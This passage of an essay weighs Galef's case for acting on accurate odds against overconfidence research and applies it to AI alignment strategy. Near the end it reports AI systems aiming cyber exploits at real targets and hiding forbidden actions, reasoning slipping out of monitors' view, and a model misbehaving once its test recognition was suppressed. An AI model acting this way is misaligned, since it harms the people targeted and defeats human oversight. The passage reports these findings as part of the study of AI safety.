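The best evidence against Galef here comes from Burkhard, Siren and colleagues (2023), who pooled 199 studies in a meta-analysis, *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained*. They found that firms with overconfident chief executives performed better on average, partly because those executives took more strategic risks. Most founders can't survive several failed bets, as an established firm can. Ordinary executives may also be too cautious, since they may lose their jobs if a project fails, while most of the gain from a successful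 one goes to shareholders. Overconfidence would then push them towards bets that were also worth taking on accurate odds. Galef could accept all of this, but she would still need another way to get cautious executives to take those risks.

Some of the disagreement comes from using "overconfidence" for several errors. People can overestimate their own performance, rank themselves too highly against others, or be too certain that their estimates are right. Kraft, Guenther and colleagues (2022), in *Overconfidence and entrepreneurship*, pooled 62 studies and found that these errors had different effects at different phases of building a company. The most useful test for Galef's purposes would record the odds founders give at the start and compare founders with similar prospects but different estimates. Cooper and colleagues planned to follow their firms for two more years. That would have shown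 how the owners' odds compared with the results, but not what the same owners would have done with less confidence.

### How effort varies with the odds

Yudkowsky's impression that most people need a chance of about 70% implies that motivation rises with the odds. In 1957 the psychologist John Atkinson proposed a model in which it rises and then falls. He assumed that the pull of a task depends on the chance of success, P, multiplied by how satisfying success would be, and that success is more satisfying the harder the task. He set that satisfaction equal to 1 − P, so that

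pull of the task = M × P × (1 − P),

where M is the strength of a person's desire to achieve.

A project has little pull when success is almost certain, because it is dull, or when failure is almost certain, because there is little hope. The pull is strongest at even odds, where P(1 − P) is 0.25. At 10% it is 0.09, a little over a third of the peak, and at 1% it is about a twenty-fifth of the peak. If this is right, a founder with Musk's estimate feels much less pull than one who thinks the odds are even. But the model doesn't support Yudkowsky's figure, because the pull is 0.21 at both 30% and 70%.

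Atkinson added a second term for the fear of failure. He assumed that failure is more embarrassing the easier the task is, so this term is also proportional to P(1 − P), but it makes a task less attractive. Someone whose fear outweighs the desire to achieve will therefore find tasks at even odds the least attractive and prefer very easy or very hard ones.

The central prediction has held up fairly well for people choosing between games and puzzles. Cooper and colleagues cite laboratory work by David McClelland in which people who did well in an entrepreneurial role preferred moderate risks, where their skill could make a difference. The prediction about fearful people has held up less well, because in later experiments they usually preferred middling difficulty too, only less strongly. A rival explanation for the preference is that people learn the most about their own ability from tasks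 of middling difficulty.

The model is worse at predicting how hard people work once they have a goal. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who spent decades studying goals at work, found that effort and performance kept rising as goals became harder, as long as people were committed to the goal and able to pursue it. This gives Galef's case some support, since people in these studies worked hard towards goals they would often miss. But the researchers usually measured how much people got done, so someone who aimed for 20 units and finished 15 still did well, whereas a start-up that gets three quarters of the way to a working product may have nothing to sell.

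Atkinson's formula also leaves out any value of success other than pride in having done something difficult. An electric car that people want to buy is worth the same to them however unlikely it once seemed. If only this other value counts, the pull is P times the value, as in Galef's calculation, so a 10% chance pulls one seventh as strongly as a 70% chance at the same prize. A prize seven times as large would make up the difference if people responded to prizes in proportion to their size, but Yudkowsky's complaint is essentially that most people don't.

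### What Bezos and Musk can show

Bezos and Musk succeeded despite their doubts, so founders don't need to be certain of success. Judging whether certainty helps would also require knowing how many founders with similar doubts failed.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 founders expect to fail, about the proportion in Cooper's survey, and the other 950 are confident. If 4% of the doubters and 8% of the confident founders build great companies, two doubters and 76 confident founders will succeed. A writer could interview the two doubters and conclude that confidence is unnecessary, although confident founders succeed twice as often in this example. If the rates are reversed, four doubters and 38 confident founders will succeed, so most of the winners will still be confident even though doubters do better. Altman's observation about the most successful people he knows therefore has the same weakness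 as Galef's examples, since both leave out the people who failed.

Bezos and Musk may remember giving themselves lower odds than they actually did, because long odds make a better story. But hindsight could also have raised the odds they remember, since people who know how something turned out tend to remember having thought it more likely than they did.

Galef said on Clearer Thinking that Musk may have been underconfident, which she called "a weird thing to say about Elon Musk". She didn't think the same evidence existed for Bezos, because Amazon was a single attempt. Even Musk's success may not show that he was underconfident. If a hundred founders correctly give themselves a 10% chance, about ten will succeed, and those ten will look underconfident to an interviewer who never meets the other ninety. If Musk was underconfident, he isn't an example of someone working from accurate odds.

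Founders may also struggle to reach accurate odds by starting from a base rate and adjusting it, as Bezos did. *Biased Calibration* (2024) reports that showing would-be founders the results of comparable projects made them overrate themselves relative to others even more. Bastian, Fredriks and Englis (2026), in *Breaking the Status-Quo*, think founders can correct such biases if they learn about them and then monitor their own thinking.

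Foley writes in *Seeking Higher Ground*, a review of the book, that Galef found flaws in the methods of papers linking overconfidence or self-deception to success. She then asked herself how credible she would find such evidence if it supported the opposite conclusion. Some papers that favoured her own thesis had similar flaws, so she left those out as well. That was fair and a good example of the scout mindset she recommends, but it left her with less research to cite. Foley notes that the book relies more on arguments, analogies and historical examples than on academic studies.

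## Alignment research when the forecast is bad

Alignment research is a harder test of Galef's argument than a start-up is. Bezos could have found another job or started another company if Amazon had failed, whereas some alignment researchers think everyone will die if their field fails. Galef writes little about AI in her book, but other people have looked for ways to keep working on alignment despite long odds.

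A researcher may face two sets of poor odds. Her agenda, meaning her particular approach to alignment, may be unlikely to work, and humanity may be unlikely to survive whether or not it does. A failed agenda is much like a failed start-up, since she can move on to another, but the comparison fits humanity's odds of survival less well.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Researchers disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. In 2022 Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of survival so low that doubling it would take it "from 0% to 0%". A colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) said at the time that most people working full-time on alignment thought doom far less likely than Yudkowsky did.

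The time left to change the odds may be short. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) presents the November forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group that predicts when AI will reach certain levels of ability. Its forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the world's best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly thanks to AI. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The forecasters also think that companies are not on track to align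 such a system.

*Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts from April, discusses whether people working on AI safety have passed a point after which doom is likely and outside their control. It gives many reasons to think so: many governance plans had failed, AI was advancing quickly, ambitious technical research had not succeeded, and the politics had turned bad in the United States and internationally. The community had also gone "all-in" on Anthropic and lost its independence.

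*Have we already lost?* still concluded that we had not. It gave several reasons for hope, including that almost nobody wants to die because of misaligned AI and that American voters distrust the technology and the companies that make it. Improvised alignment methods had also kept working on more capable models than some people expected. The written reasoning of many models still seemed fairly honest, and nobody had seen a model deliberately sabotage a laboratory's work.

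Some of this good news looked weaker by the end of the year. In December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic's newest model was also much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which makes that reasoning harder to monitor.

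The definition of "lost" in the April series has two parts, and one can be true without the other. Doom can be likely while people still have some control over it. Someone deciding whether to work on alignment mainly needs to know how much control is left.

### What one researcher adds

A founder who decides against starting a company avoids the risk of losing it. A researcher who decides against alignment work faces the same catastrophe anyway, because AI development continues without her. Her choice therefore turns on her counterfactual contribution, the difference between what happens if she does the work and what happens if she doesn't:

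(change in the chance of success × value at stake) − cost of the work.

The value at stake is the difference in value between success and catastrophe, and the formula does not include the chance of success itself. A researcher who raises humanity's chance of survival from 5% to 5.001% therefore does as much good as one who raises it from 50% to 50.001%. Either increase is one in 100,000, which is worth 80,000 lives in expectation, counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive. Each person in a field of 2,000 would have that effect on average if together they raised the chance of survival by two percentage points.

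Her own figure could be much lower than the average. If someone equally good would otherwise have taken her job, she adds little. Her contribution could even be negative, for example if her research helps companies build dangerous systems sooner.

Humanity may get only one attempt at aligning a very powerful AI, so it can't rely on the repeated bets that Galef recommends. Researchers can still spread their bets over many agendas before that attempt, but agendas that all need ten more years will all fail if the field has only two.

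A bad forecast still matters indirectly, because it affects how far a given amount of progress moves the chance of success. People in this debate often assume that progress adds to the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and one more bit doubles that ratio. If L is the log odds in bits, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + 2^(−L)).

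This is a logistic curve, flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. Its slope is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0099 at 1%, so a small unit of progress moves the probability about 25 times less at 1% than at 50%. For example, a tenth of a bit of progress raises 50% to 51.7%, but raises 1% only to 1.07%. The curve is just as flat at 99%, so a very optimistic researcher should also expect to make little difference.

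Yudkowsky says he fought hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, burned himself out to some degree doing it, and now tries a little less hard. If his forecast is right, that is a reasonable response to being on the flat part of the curve. But research may not add to the log odds at a steady rate, since one missing idea might matter more than all the work before it.

### When the chance is very small

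In an older argument with Yudkowsky, a critic pointed out that the great start-ups had looked like good bets even if they achieved only moderate success. The critic thought an informed observer could have given Apple a medium chance of doing quite well and perhaps one chance in 100 to 1,000 of becoming huge. Google's founders committed heavily only once they had an algorithm clearly worth money.

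Alignment research has fewer benefits to fall back on if a project fails. A failed agenda can leave behind useful tools and trained people, which are worth a lot if another agenda succeeds but very little if none does and everyone dies. The critic nevertheless thought a 10% chance of one project averting a catastrophe would be far more than enough to justify it. The dispute was over whether MIRI had evidence for anything close to 10%.

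At much lower odds, expected value can become a poor guide. The standard example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, without evidence, something so terrible that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the money. Speyer's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* applies the example to hope. If humanity's odds are microscopic, an appeal to how wonderful the future could be has the same structure as the mugger's threat.

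A low probability alone doesn't make a bet Pascalian. Speyer points out that wearing a seat belt on a short car journey is sensible even though the chance of a serious crash is around one in 100 million. Unlike the odds in Pascal's mugging, that figure is based on evidence, namely crash statistics. Speyer also distinguishes between the odds a person's best model gives and the odds after allowing that the model may be wrong. Suppose a researcher's model gives humanity a 0.01% chance of survival, but she thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the chance of survival is 30%. Her overall estimate should then be about 3%, three hundred times what the model alone gives.

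An individual researcher is most likely to go wrong in estimating her own effect. An estimate of one in 100,000 is defensible if it is her share of something the whole field could plausibly achieve. If she instead multiplied a string of guesses to get one in a trillion, the chance that her work does harm in a way she never considered could easily be larger, so she can't tell whether its expected value is positive.

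### Dying with dignity

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky proposed that people stop trying to motivate themselves with the hope of saving humanity and instead try to help it die with a little more dignity. Because of the date, readers could take this as a joke, but Ladish reports in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* hearing Yudkowsky say basically all of it on other days.

Despite its name, the proposal is to keep trying to improve humanity's odds of survival. Yudkowsky measures dignity in the log of those odds, so a project that doubles a tiny chance of survival adds one bit. Raising the chance from 0.001% to 0.002% counts as much as raising it from 1% to about 2%. He also gives a hundred personal points to anyone who adds one point to humanity's dignity. This gives researchers a reachable goal to replace one they will probably miss.

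Under the proposal, researchers also can't assume that their own scheme will work. The argument for assuming it is that everyone dies anyway if the scheme fails, so only the worlds where it works are worth planning for. Yudkowsky replies that people rarely stop at one such assumption. When they meet another unwelcome claim, they decide that they are doomed if it's true, and assume that it's false as well. After three independent assumptions with a 20% chance each, they are planning for a world that has a 0.8% chance of being real. He thinks that if humanity survives, it will be through unexpected good luck, and that people who kept an accurate picture of their situation will be best placed to use it.

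Ladish thinks a researcher can legitimately work on one thing that has to go right, even if the other necessary parts probably won't come together in time. Suppose survival needs both a technical advance and an international agreement, each independently 10% likely, for a 1% chance overall. Raising the chance of the technical advance to 20% would raise the chance of survival to 2%. The researcher can work on the advance without believing the agreement will happen, as long as she includes its 10% chance when she estimates the odds of survival.

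Log odds can mislead when a project is a gamble. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%, and a funder can choose between two projects. The first is certain to raise that chance to 2%. The second has a 10% chance of raising it to 20% and otherwise has no effect.

| Project | Overall chance of survival | Bits gained, using the overall chance | Bits gained, averaged over outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure rise to 2% | 2.0% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
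| 10% chance of a rise to 20% | 2.9% | 1.56 | 0.46 |

The gamble gives humanity the better chance of survival, and it also scores higher if the funder works out the overall chance first and then converts it to bits. If the funder instead converts each outcome to bits and averages them, the sure project scores higher, because going from 1% to 20% earns only 4.6 times as many bits as going from 1% to 2%, even though the increase in probability is nineteen times as large. Yudkowsky defines dignity by humanity's odds of survival, which fits the overall calculation better. Someone who thinks of dignity as points to collect could easily average the bits and turn down good gambles.

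Used correctly, the score ranks projects that start from the same odds in the same order as their overall probabilities do, so it changes how the choice feels without changing which project is best. But it distorts comparisons between projects that start from different odds. One commenter argued that a small, fixed increase in the chance of survival makes more of a difference when the chance is low. That is true of dignity, since going from 1% to 2% adds more than seventeen times as many bits as going from 50% to 51%. Both increases save the same number of lives in expectation, so a researcher who values every bit equally will give up too much of her life for progress when the odds are very low.

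### Outs, and effort without hope

Readers were sharply divided over the proposal. One commenter wrote in a popular reply that "dignity" amounted to giving up, and that they would never fight as hard for it as for a wonderful future. Another reader, having concluded that nobody knew what to do and that the experts could not be counted on, finally decided to try to solve alignment.

Ladish found the phrase demotivating because it made him think of terminally ill patients. He prefers a strategy from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which a player who is losing badly works out which cards, called outs, could still win the game, and plays as if one might come. The player knows defeat is likely but keeps trying to win until the game ends. Ladish considers this the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a better attitude, and thinks it may mean spending most of one's time looking for outs.

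Critics objected that card players can often count their outs, the cards that would still let them win, while nobody knows humanity's. A supposed out may not be one, and a desperate move towards it could destroy others that nobody had noticed. One possible out is that the situation is less bad than it looks, and in that case ordinary careful play will usually do better than a desperate move. Ladish answered that increasing dignity is no easier than playing to outs when nobody knows how to win. He knew of no outs himself and was working on things that an out might require.

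This is a reasonable way to work without a plan, but it makes the card game a poor comparison. The player should risk everything on drawing one card because they know no other card can win. Researchers who don't know what could work should mostly do things that would help in many possible situations, such as training good people or gaining time.

Another writer in the same community questioned whether people need hope to work hard, and imagined three people. Alice thinks her plan is 80% likely to work, feels good about it and works hard. Bob gives his plan less than a 10% chance, but he is proud of himself and his colleagues for attempting it and works just as hard. Carol's odds are as bad as Bob's and she feels frustrated and hopeless, but she works hard too, perhaps from habit or because she has something to protect. Bob is close to what Galef recommends. Carol is harder for Galef to explain,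 because the thought that the bet is worth taking doesn't encourage her. The writer knew people like Bob and sometimes felt like Carol, but gave no evidence about how long someone like Carol can continue.

Short timelines can make people's efforts less effective as well as harder to sustain. An organizer at PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, found that people who expected the end within three years became frustrated with protests, which grow slowly, and preferred to hope that a single post or video would go viral. The organizer wanted a steady strategy lasting three to six years, with some benefits along the way. If Lifland and colleagues are right, much of that strategy could come too late, so its value depends heavily on what it achieves in the first year.

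### Changing the plan

Accurate odds are most useful when they change what people do. MIRI had worked on technical alignment for much of its existence. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first, because it had grown more doubtful that technical research could succeed soon enough unless governments gave the field more time. Like Archambeau, MIRI revised its plan when its chances seemed to drop, though it kept some research going. The new plan may still have poor odds, since MIRI wants an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI and governments have not agreed to one.

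A dispute over interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, more closely matches Galef's calculated gamble. The ambitious version of this research aims to explain a neural network completely by breaking it into understandable parts. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had given up that aim. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to separate a model's internal activity into simpler features. It had improved the technical scores of these tools without learning whether they were useful. When the team tested them on practical tasks, several of its predictions failed.

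The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and checks its progress on tasks with measurable results. It followed the example of some work at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misalignment in one set of tests, largely because it had become good at recognizing tests. Researchers partly suppressed that recognition inside the model, despite a very incomplete understanding of how the model worked, and it then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Google DeepMind still calls ambitious interpretability "one bet among several", and argues only that an additional researcher will probably achieve more with the practical approach.

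Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He grants that full understanding may be impossible but thinks that few other projects could pay off as well. Future models may differ greatly from today's, and a method that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning. As evidence of progress, he notes that researchers in 2022 needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models it trained to be easy to interpret. He acknowledges that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far.

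Gao's case sounds much like Galef's, but her test requires estimating both the payoff and the chance of getting it, and he describes only the payoff. One commenter complained about the habit of naming something probably impossible, saying how good it would be, and proposing to try it. Another defended the ambitious agendas as promising, meaning that they could produce results with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of help from AI.

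Over the following year the chance of success appeared to rise while the time available shrank. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts together. From preliminary checks of one modern language model, he estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main job, counting their positive and negative responses separately, and that 2–4% remained unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

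Two months later Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long pursued full understanding, had moved towards work likely to help within 6 to 18 months. A main reason he gave was the growing need to detect and investigate misbehaviour in current models, so the change is not evidence that Cammarata is wrong. If the payoffs are equal, an agenda with a 30% chance of success given ten years is a worse bet than one with a 5% chance this year when the chance of having those ten years is less than one in six. But AI researchers might do ten years' work much faster, in which case the slower agenda could still finish in time.
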